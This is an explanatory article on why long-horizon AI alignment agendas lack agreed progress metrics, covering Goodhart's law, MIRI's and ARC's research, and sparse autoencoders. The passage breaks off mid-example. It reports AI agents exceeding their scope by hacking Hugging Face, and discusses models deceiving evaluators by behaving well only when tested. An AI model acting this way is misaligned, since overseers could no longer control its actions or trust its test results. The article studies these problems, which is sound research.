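# Why long-horizon AI alignment agendas have no agreed measures of progress

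## Why agendas with a distant payoff lack a measure of success

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Some of this work concerns products already in use, but in much of it researchers develop theories, inspection tools and training methods that they hope will work on systems far more capable than today's. Nobody can yet observe whether they will, so researchers judge their progress by indirect measures, and they have not agreed on which of these to trust.

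Other parts of machine learning have largely avoided this problem. Researchers who design architectures, the structures of neural networks, compare their designs by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The log-perplexity is the average, over the whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Exponentiating it gives the perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would score 4, the same as guessing at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better, so if two designs are trained with the same amount of computation and one has lower perplexity, researchers count that design as progress.

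Alignment researchers have no agreed number for measuring progress. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Samuel Marks, 2025) proposes one for alignment auditing, a single branch of the field. By Marks's account, architecture researchers know exactly what they are trying to do and how to tell if it is working, while alignment researchers argue about both. Newcomers to alignment are unsure what to work on, and the opinions of a few senior people decide which approaches look promising.

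Both situations appear in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce major new results in mathematics. The post proposes that developers agree on a perplexity limit and not go past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". It reports capability to two decimal places, but for monitoring it gives only one example of what a milestone might be, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written-out reasoning.

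Perplexity also has defects. OpenAI notes that developers test on different texts, which makes their figures hard to compare, and that perplexity does not reflect the large gains from letting a model reason at length before it answers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Marks concedes that the true goal of architecture research is something more like networks that learn rich representations efficiently, so perplexity is a proxy too. Researchers trust it because, over several generations of models, lower perplexity arrived together with abilities that anyone could check, such as GPT-2's coherent paragraphs and GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Alignment research for future systems has no comparable results against which to check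 a proxy.

### The terms

A *long-horizon agenda* is a research programme intended to help only once AI systems are much more capable than today's. A *progress metric* is a number or test result whose improvement researchers accept as evidence that the work is advancing. The *proxy* is what researchers measure now, and the *target* is what the agenda is meant to achieve. *Ground truth* is the independently known correct answer against which researchers can score a method. For a chess program, ground truth is the result of the game. For a tool that searches models for hidden goals, it is whether the model has one, which researchers usually know only when they planted the goal themselves.

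*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimize for the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed it in monetary policy in 1975.

### What stands in the way of intermediate measures

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined the AI company Anthropic, wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Car makers crash test cars, and the results give a good idea of what would happen on the road. If the tests miss a problem, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gave four reasons why an apparent success in AI safety could be more misleading than a successful crash test.

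*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws the contrast more formally. It describes capabilities research as a tight loop in which researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. In alignment, the signal that matters is whether a deployed model takes a harmful action its developers did not intend. Nobody can safely collect that signal for an advanced system, because that means putting the system where it could do serious damage and watching what it does.

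*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes capability, which concerns what systems can do, from alignment, which also concerns what they must not do. One success is enough to demonstrate an ability, but no number of clean tests can demonstrate that a behaviour will never occur. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof by Ayushi Agarwal that finitely many observations cannot in general certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. This worst-case result about certification still allows estimates over a stated range of situations, which is what most metrics offer anyway. The harder problem is that researchers cannot currently sample the situations of interest.

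**The system does not exist yet.** Karnofsky calls this the lab mice problem, because alignment researchers resemble doctors who must study human medicine on mice alone. In 2022 few AI systems deceived their supervisors in any robust way, so researchers had little to practise on. They now have much more. Großmann recounts an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but went on because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a later interview, Karnofsky says that safety work used to be frustrating and short of feedback, and is now the reverse. His original essay had correctly called the lab mice problem temporary. But a long-horizon agenda is by definition for systems still to come, so its researchers have better systems to study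 but still can't test their work on the ones it is meant for.

**Later failures may differ in kind from today's.** Systems far beyond human ability might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another becomes hopeless. They might alter their own internal workings so that attempts to read them give misleading results, or plan with concepts that no human could follow. Karnofsky compares preparing for this to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials, and is not confident either way about whether such systems will come. Bowkis and colleagues rely on a weaker premise, that the range of possible misbehaviour grows with capability. A test suite that covers today's failures would then cover a shrinking share of the whole, and a method could score steadily better on every known failure but still fail on the first system that misbehaves in a new way.

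**A capable system may behave well because someone is testing it.** Suppose developers change their training method and then catch fewer deceptions. Karnofsky gives three possible explanations. The system may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught, so that it deceives only when it expects to get away with it. All three produce the same improvement in the statistics. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years while running a sophisticated doping operation.

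A related worry, the King Lear problem, is that an AI system's good behaviour, even if real for now, may not last once the system has power. Lear's daughters were loving while he was deciding their inheritance and contemptuous once they held power. Similarly, Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Investigators can test a car on the road, but they cannot, or at least should not, give an AI system a real chance to disempower people to see whether the system takes it. Today's models already show the beginnings of this difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) found that 24 of 37 open models could tell test conditions apart better than chance.

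**A partial result may be worth nothing until the whole is finished.** Großmann observes that very small failure rates still add up when a system runs millions of times. Suppose a single failure is enough for catastrophe, and a system has a million independent chances to fail. A method that cuts the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 improves the measured rate tenfold, but it still leaves ten expected failures, and the chance of having none is below one in 20,000. That chance rises to 90 percent only when the failure rate falls to about one in ten million. This reasoning depends on one failure being catastrophic. Where harms are local and repairable, a tenfold cut in failures is worth roughly what it appears to be worth.

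Individually sound findings can also fail to combine into strong evidence of safety. Bowkis and colleagues describe the end product of alignment research as an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. This assessment combines many findings whose errors may be correlated. Three tests that each miss a schemer 10 percent of the time will all miss it 0.1 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they share the same blind spot. A researcher who adds the third test has a new result to publish in either case, even though the test may not improve safety.

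**Researchers disagree about the target.** Marks illustrates this with an imagined conversation between Alice, an alignment researcher, and Bob. Alice says her goal is for AI systems to robustly behave as their developers intend. Bob asks if she means resisting users who trick a model into misbehaving, and she says not really. He then asks if she means stopping models from gaming their coding tests or from flattering users. Alice says those are closer, but she regards them as test cases for a general solution. If a fix for one did nothing for the other, she would consider it good, but she would have to see how it worked to decide whether it was "real" progress.

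The disagreement is wider outside the laboratories. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) states that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. Großmann distinguishes what the target should be from what people want, and adds that the answer may change over time, partly because AI systems influence their users. Even a small target involves contested choices. Researchers removing gender bias from word representations deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", which required someone to decide which associations are stereotypes and which are part of the words' meaning.

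Disagreement about human values most affects agendas with broad targets. People who disagree deeply about values can still agree that an AI system should not secretly sabotage its developers' work, and the safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe requires little more than that. Agendas with narrow targets like this one mainly face the four earlier obstacles.

### When the number rises and nothing else does

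A proxy can improve while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same. For example, a hypothetical model lies in 20 percent of the conversations where lying would benefit it, both in tests and in ordinary use, so its honesty score is 80 percent. The developers train it to raise that score, and the model learns to spot tests. It now recognizes 90 percent of the test conversations and lies in only 2 percent of those. It lies as often as before in the tests it doesn't recognize and in all ordinary use. The measured rate of lying is 0.9 × 2 percent plus 0.1 × 20 percent, or 3.8 percent. The honesty score has risen from 80 to 96.2 percent, but honesty in ordinary use is still 80 percent, and the developers can't discover this from the score alone.

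This is an example of Goodhart's law, which has milder and harsher forms. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) represents the proxy M as the sum of the goal G and a discrepancy ξ, so that M = G + ξ. It models optimization as keeping only the cases where M exceeds some threshold, then raising the threshold.

- With no Goodhart effect, proxy and goal stay correlated and the goal approaches its maximum.
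- In the benign case the correlation fades away, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- In the weak case the expected value of the goal gets stuck somewhere short of the maximum.
- In the strong case the goal falls to its minimum.

The honesty score above is an example of the weak case. Which case applies depends heavily on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal has twice the variance, then about two thirds of a very high proxy score reflects real achievement, however high the threshold is. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme achievements, the highest scores come almost entirely from error. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, where large errors also tend to accompany poor performance on the goal, the expected value of the goal falls towards zero as the threshold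 rises.

So a metric can survive optimization, and citing Goodhart's law is not enough to refute one. But to tell which case a metric falls into, a researcher needs to know how the goal and the discrepancy behave, and the two authors note that nobody has access to either in real settings. Architecture researchers can roughly get around this by looking at what their finished models can do, but for a long-horizon agenda that check is years away. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of model evaluation and safety, describes the same problem across the field, where benchmark scores, training rewards and safety metrics can all improve while the properties they stand for remain uncertain. The review also found no single protocol that covers the several dimensions of safety and that developers apply consistently to leading models.

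### Is alignment measurable at all?

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring degrees of misalignment is "impossible in principle". On this argument, scoring how far a system falls short of the true objective requires a formal statement of that objective. Misalignment arises because people cannot write one and give the system a simplified proxy instead. If developers could reliably measure the gap between the proxy and the objective, they could use that measure to build a better proxy. Because they cannot build one, LaCroix concludes that no such measure exists and that any attempt to benchmark alignment is circular. LaCroix exempts simple, well-specified tasks, where checking a proxy against the goal may be feasible.

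The argument does not fully support its conclusion, because its first step relies on the assumption that measuring something requires a formula for it. People can often measure things without one. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of recognizing a bus in a photograph. Hardly anyone could specify what makes the answer correct, yet people judge it easily, and a panel could count a program's mistakes over a thousand pictures. The same panel could read a thousand transcripts and count those in which an assistant plainly misled its user.

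Measuring a gap also doesn't necessarily show how to close it. A road test can show that a car's real emissions differ from its laboratory emissions without giving any engineer a design for a cleaner engine. When a measurement does help with the design, the process is ordinary iteration, with a better proxy after each round, and isn't circular.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) offers a possible counterexample. It models the world as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and defines a degree of alignment as the expected change in how well the states satisfy given values when an agent follows a given set of norms. LaCroix could fairly reply that the calculation starts after someone has specified the values, which is the step in dispute. The definition shows only that degrees of alignment make sense relative to a stated target. LaCroix may not even need to deny this,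 since he would replace the question "is it aligned?" with whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost, which already assumes that people can distinguish more alignment from less.

A narrower claim remains, and it is the one that poses a problem for long-horizon agendas. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks like the bus from tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. If no one can reliably tell whether a very capable system's research plan is honest, a panel of readers will still produce a percentage, but it will have a bias of unknown size. This need not be permanent, since better tools or better-assisted judges might shrink the bias. At present, though, the systems for which human judgement would fail are largely the ones these agendas are meant for.

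For every proposed progress metric, it therefore matters what the number measures and what links that quantity to the target. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and its link to the target is a record of several model generations whose abilities people could test. The invented honesty score measures how often the model lies in conversations that the developers wrote. Its link to the target is the assumption that the model behaves the same way everywhere else, which is false in the example.

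## Mathematical theory of agents and networks: reviewers' judgement and a test against sampling

Some alignment researchers prove theorems. Other mathematicians can check the proofs, so these results are more certain than most in the field, but a proof does not show whether the theorem is relevant to the safety of a future AI system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relied on experts who read its papers to judge relevance. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead adopted a numerical test that its theory can fail.

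### What MIRI tried to formalize

MIRI is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2013 it turned to technical research, mainly on an agenda it called *agent foundations*. Its researchers believed that nobody could yet say, even for a computer with unlimited processing power, what it would mean for a machine to reason and choose reliably. They wanted to work that out before anyone built a machine for which it mattered.

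Much of the work concerned *logical uncertainty*. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about things like tomorrow's weather, but it requires a reasoner to give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. A machine that has not calculated the trillionth digit of π should be able to give "it is a 7" a probability of about one in ten, but the standard theory does not allow this because the digit follows from the definition of π. MIRI also studied *reflective reasoning*, in which a machine reasons about programs like itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine that acts only on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same rules of proof.

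Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, in 2016. They treated the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a contract that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Their criterion for good reasoning is that no betting strategy a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a limited sum. They proved that an algorithm meeting this criterion exists and that any algorithm meeting it has many other desirable properties. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

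Every step of this appears to be correct. But judging how much nearer it brings safe AI requires knowing which other theorems are missing, and whether real systems will resemble the idealized reasoners closely enough for any of the theorems to apply. MIRI's researchers compared their work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess. Practical chess programs later approximated that ideal, and people can credit Shannon with progress because they have since watched those programs win. A reader in 1950 could have verified his reasoning without learning how far away a strong chess program was.

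Holden Karnofsky, then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the lack of feedback as early as 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. Among other things, he complained that the institute resisted feedback loops. It had extremely ambitious goals and believed that its people had unusual insight, yet it had passed up chances to test that belief by attempting something outsiders would recognize as impressive. Such success would have been evidence of the researchers' general ability, but it would not have shown that they had picked the right problem.

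### Open Philanthropy's review

Four years later Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and it was deciding whether to support MIRI. Its staff found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate and set up an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about reflective reasoning.

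Two of the funder's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. The funder also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, so its researchers presented it in person to Christiano and programme officer Daniel Dewey. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda might matter. Then the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

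They asked how relevant the agenda was to reducing risk, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of the one on reflective reasoning. Their most quantitative judgement was that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

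That measures output, and it would be the same whether the student had worked on a central problem or a useless one. The judgement about relevance came closer to what needed measuring, but Open Philanthropy called it particularly tentative. The advisers also disagreed. Christiano had thought about these questions the longest and tended to be the most optimistic, which the funder noted might be because he understood the alignment problem better. An outsider could equally suspect that people who spend years on a question come to overrate work on it. The reviews gave no way to decide between these explanations.

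Before the process began, MIRI predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion than they did, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews provided almost no evidence about its progress. For an observer who starts with a 50 percent probability that MIRI has made substantial progress, unimpressed reviewers leave that probability unchanged if they would be unimpressed 80 percent of the time in both cases. If they would be unimpressed 60 percent of the time given progress and 90 percent of the time without it, the probability falls to 40 percent. But any research group could make MIRI's prediction, and a funder who always accepted it could never count a poor review against anyone. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to its existing methods.

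It gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering and rejecting $1.5 million a year for two years. It reasoned in part that its own assessment might be wrong, since so few people were clearly qualified to make one. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date and planned another doubling of its research team.

A year later Open Philanthropy awarded $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a single very positive review of logical induction, by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding and who was interested in AI safety. The funder had previously found nobody with those qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's work. On balance its advisers' views still left it sceptical, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely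 valuable". One informed enthusiast can be a reasonable basis for backing a long shot, but relying on one made the size of the grant depend heavily on whom the funder happened to find.

MIRI later became pessimistic about its own research. In 2020 it reported that another line of work, begun in 2017 and mostly unpublished, had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that MIRI would prioritise policy and public communication over it. This verdict was about the speed of research, on which proofs and reviews had given little information, and neither statement withdrew a theorem. The advisers' conditional judgement of 2016 has held up better than their grading of the papers, since the strongest AI systems ten years later are products of deep learning.

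### A number for ARC's theory

Christiano, the most optimistic of the four advisers, later founded ARC. Its theory concerns trained neural networks rather than ideal reasoners, and for several years it had no measure of progress either. Eric Neyman writes in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) that the researchers had "no particular benchmark" for deciding whether their methods were good enough. They now compare those methods with sampling, the simplest way to find out what a network does, which involves running it many times.

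To estimate how often a model produces a catastrophic output, a developer can run it on random inputs and have a second program check the results. If catastrophes occur once in a billion inputs, a million runs will almost certainly contain none. A very capable model might also recognize inputs designed to elicit such an output.

ARC wants to calculate the answer from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and calls such a calculation a *mechanistic estimate*. For example, a network might have one neuron, which doubles its input and replaces any negative result with zero. Its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To find the average output by sampling, a researcher would run thousands of inputs through the network and take the mean of the outputs. But the weight and the bell curve determine the average, which is 2/√(2π), or about 0.798, so the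 researcher can calculate it without running the network.

In larger networks, ARC uses a method called cumulant propagation. It summarizes the values in one layer with statistics (averages, variances, correlations and more complicated relations among several neurons), then uses the weights to calculate the same statistics for the next layer. Keeping more statistics makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

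A mechanistic estimate may use a few runs of a network, but it may not assume that the network behaves the same way on other inputs. Neyman gives the example of a network whose structure suggests an average output of 0 but which returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is practically 0, because nothing in the network's structure suggests that the untried inputs are similar. This refusal to generalize is meant for networks that behave well only when they recognize a test, though it looks perverse for an ordinary network. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", as Mike Winer, a researcher there, acknowledges in a 2026 overview of its work.

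The criterion is precise. Suppose a network answers correctly 90 percent of the time. If each correct answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The standard error of an average over N samples is 0.3/√N, which is 0.003 for 10,000 samples, so the sampled figure will usually fall between 89.7 and 90.3 percent. A mechanistic estimate passes at this sample size if its typical error is no larger than 0.003 and it uses no more computation than 10,000 runs of the network. With 40,000 runs, the sampling error halves to 0.0015, and the mechanistic estimate's typical error must be no larger than that for the same amount of computation.

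ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do this if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the network, and no human needs to understand it. A method could pass the test trivially if the explanation simply contained the answer, 0.9, so ARC requires the method to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network and scores its average error.

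Neyman reasons that a method that matches sampling in the worst case, where a network has little structure to exploit, should do much better than sampling where there is a lot. This matters because the purpose is to find events that sampling would miss. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. The part of the plan that still needs evidence is the conjecture that trained networks generally allow savings like this.

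### AlgZoo

In January 2026 Jacob Hilton of ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks on which anyone can try the test. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), while language models have billions or trillions. The *AlgZoo* networks perform four kinds of task, which involve the median of a sequence, the position of the median, the longest cycle, and the position of the second-largest number. ARC has spent by far the most time on the last.

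Its second-largest models are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update a small internal memory after each. A model with d neurons that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters. ARC has studied three of them closely.

| Neurons and sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 10 | errs about once in 13,000 inputs | fully understood, far cheaper than sampling |
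| 4 and 3 | 32 | 98.5 percent | roughly matches sampling, more or less understood |
| 16 and 10 | 432 | 95.3 percent | no adequate estimate |

The 10-parameter model is meant to identify the smaller of two numbers. ARC showed that the difference between its two output scores follows a linear formula in each of six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. In four regions the formula guarantees the right answer. In the other two its coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the model errs only in a sliver where the two inputs are almost the same. The size of the sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

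ARC also uses a stricter test called surprise accounting, which counts the bits of coincidence that an explanation leaves unexplained or that have to be checked by hand. ARC counted about 40 bits for the 10-parameter model: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the four easy regions, and about 22 for confirming the near-equality in the other two. That total plausibly equals the amount of selection that training applied to produce the model, and ARC defines full understanding as a match between these two quantities.

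ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter model do. One, for instance, roughly stores the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent input. Most of the other neurons have denser connections. The researchers used these findings to design by hand a larger network that solves the task with 99 percent accuracy, but they could not use their understanding of the trained model to estimate its accuracy well. Many interpretability researchers would consider five identified neurons and a working imitation a respectable result, as they would a circuit, which is a small part of a network that accounts for a behaviour. But the model remains unsolved under ARC's criterion, and Hilton wrote that merely matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough.

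Several outsiders took up the challenge. In the comments under *AlgZoo*, one gave a formula that reproduces 99.2 percent of the variation in the activity of four neurons (R² = 0.992). Another described how the network encodes positions and distinguishes the largest number from the second largest. The reply was a request for a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. An explanation can closely fit the activity of some neurons and still be badly wrong about what the whole network does.

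Later in 2026, after Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, a commenter on his post *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) made a bolder claim, reporting a complete account of the 432-parameter model. The account attributes every error to two inputs of neighbouring rank that are too close to separate, and gives an accuracy of 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure. The code is private. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because a sampled figure has its own error. Reducing that error to one unit in the last printed digit would take about 45 billion samples. If both figures came from the same inputs, however, they would agree automatically. The comment also includes no comparison of error against computation over altered copies of the model, which ARC's challenge requires. In the same discussion, ARC's side described explaining the AlgZoo models as a future milestone.

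### Random networks and a public contest

ARC has had more success with much larger, untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, with weights drawn at random. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), proves that for a fixed number of layers, ARC's method needs less computation than sampling by a factor of about the width, so it is more efficient once the layers are wide enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of compute budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation.

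The method also did better than sampling on rare events. Using as much computation as N sampling runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent. An event that rare would usually not occur in any of the N runs. ARC measured computation in arithmetic operations, though, and the method often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimized its code for the hardware.

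The new criterion seems to have changed the research as well as measuring its progress. ARC had described cumulant propagation in 2022, but found the details that made the method accurate only after it set out to beat sampling. This is a modest example of the benefit architecture researchers get from perplexity, which they can use to tell which of two versions is better.

To speed up the work, ARC launched a contest in 2026 with over $100,000 in prizes. Contestants estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed limit on computation, and may use any method, including sampling. The best algorithms in Phase 1, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, were not mechanistic, though ARC had strongly expected them to be. According to jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311, one team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the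 true value and found that it would still have placed only about fifth.

The entry by skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used careful sampling and scored 4.2 times better than the ordinary sampling reference. It ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs, spread as evenly as possible in all directions, so the choice of inputs did not depend on any network's weights. A contestant could therefore score much better on ARC's measure without learning anything about how a particular network works. ARC had partly foreseen this. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC sets aside a second prize for the method that most improves understanding, states a preference for mechanistic methods over heavy sampling, and chooses the winner at its own discretion. ARC therefore relies on expert judgement alongside the score, though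 less than MIRI had to.

Contestants also found weaknesses in the scoring. According to jamesrahenry, an error in counting computation let one participant roughly double the available budget, and the participant then reported the error. The organizers removed two leading entries whose scores were about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain.

None of this refutes ARC's bet, because the outcome depends on the shape of the network. When jamesrahenry varied width and depth, formulas and sampling performed almost equally at the Phase 1 dimensions, and greater width favoured formulas. At a width of 1,024, formulas stayed ahead beyond 48 layers. Phase 2 was scheduled to close on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. It used networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, well inside the range where these measurements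 favour formulas. If a mechanistic method won there, the result would reflect the choice of dimensions more than it would inform us about trained networks.

### From tiny networks to large ones

ARC treats tiny models as a test that any method for large ones must pass. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so Hilton argues that explaining the AlgZoo models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. On this view, failure to explain a model with 432 parameters is strong evidence that nobody is close to fully explaining one with a trillion. It is weaker evidence against less ambitious tools. A monitor that only has to catch one kind of deception might work without a complete explanation of the model.

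Success would be harder to interpret, as ARC's own results show. ARC explained the 10-parameter model by checking the regions of the input plane one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so ARC would not accept this approach as an explanation of a much deeper network. Its method for random networks treats the activity in each layer as a bell curve and then corrects for the most important departures, but the departures it ignores can become important during training. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step, which ARC has not found, is to update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights.

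ARC would therefore learn little from solving one more small model unless the solution came from a general procedure. It is looking for an algorithm whose computation grows no faster than that of training, and it is prepared to drop methods that scale worse. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of networks exist, but he sees a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of finding structure in a network and using it. Winer writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag", whereas MIRI's reviewers had no comparable sign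 to watch for.

The sampling test covers only part of what ARC would need. Winer's list of essential ingredients also includes a way to identify structure during training, a way to handle real-world inputs (which no formula describes), and a mathematical definition of the behaviour to aim for. ARC has spent very little time on the last two. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that the definition is the real difficulty, because the same action may be helpful or manipulative depending on facts about people that appear nowhere in a network's weights. ARC proposes to estimate the answers to questions that people could settle by looking. One example is the chance that something would seem horribly wrong to people if they investigated an incident. That chance should rise when a model starts trying to take control, unless the model can do so in a way an investigation would miss.

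## Explained variance in sparse autoencoders

ARC tries to calculate what a network will do from its weights. Most researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have instead tried to identify the concepts a model uses while it works. From 2023, many of them used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this, and they judged each new design mainly by one number, explained variance.

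It is hard to read concepts directly from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The *superposition hypothesis* proposes that this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space (a pattern across many neurons) instead of its own neuron. These patterns overlap a little, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Researchers call these directions *features*. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), the activation at the word "Canada" might be the sum of features for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C".

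An SAE is a small network trained to split activations back into such parts. Its learned directions are its *latents*, and researchers hoped they would match the model's features. Researchers could then read an activation as a list of concepts and notice, for instance, that a model represents a statement as false while asserting it. Reading activations this way would be valuable for a long-horizon agenda because it does not depend on the model's behaviour, which a capable system might adjust during tests. Early SAEs produced recognizable latents, such as ones for DNA sequences and legal terms, and by 2024 developers had trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

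### How researchers train and score an SAE

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list z of latent values, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that latent's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts both parts to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant λ. Without the penalty, an SAE could use thousands of latents at once, and nobody could interpret the result. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Several newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. An SAE's L0 is the average number of active latents per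 input.

Researchers score the reconstruction by

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is the average over inputs. The denominator is the error from guessing the average activation every time. An SAE that does no better than this guess scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Explained variance is easy to compute and doesn't require knowing a model's true features. Researchers plotted it against L0, the number of active latents, and counted a design as an advance if it reconstructed better at the same L0. They used it much as architecture researchers use perplexity. Treating it as a measure of progress toward finding the true features relied on the assumption that an SAE with only a few active latents can reconstruct well only if those latents match the true features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses an extreme case to show that this assumption cannot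 hold in general. An SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every activation, and so reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent while explaining nothing.

### A better score with the wrong features

The assumption can also fail for small, ordinary-looking SAEs. Suppose a model has two features at right angles, one marking fiction and the other marking statements that the model represents as false. Each has strength 1 when present. Both are present in 9 percent of inputs, each is present alone in 1 percent, and neither is present in 89 percent. Suppose also that the SAE is limited to one latent per input.

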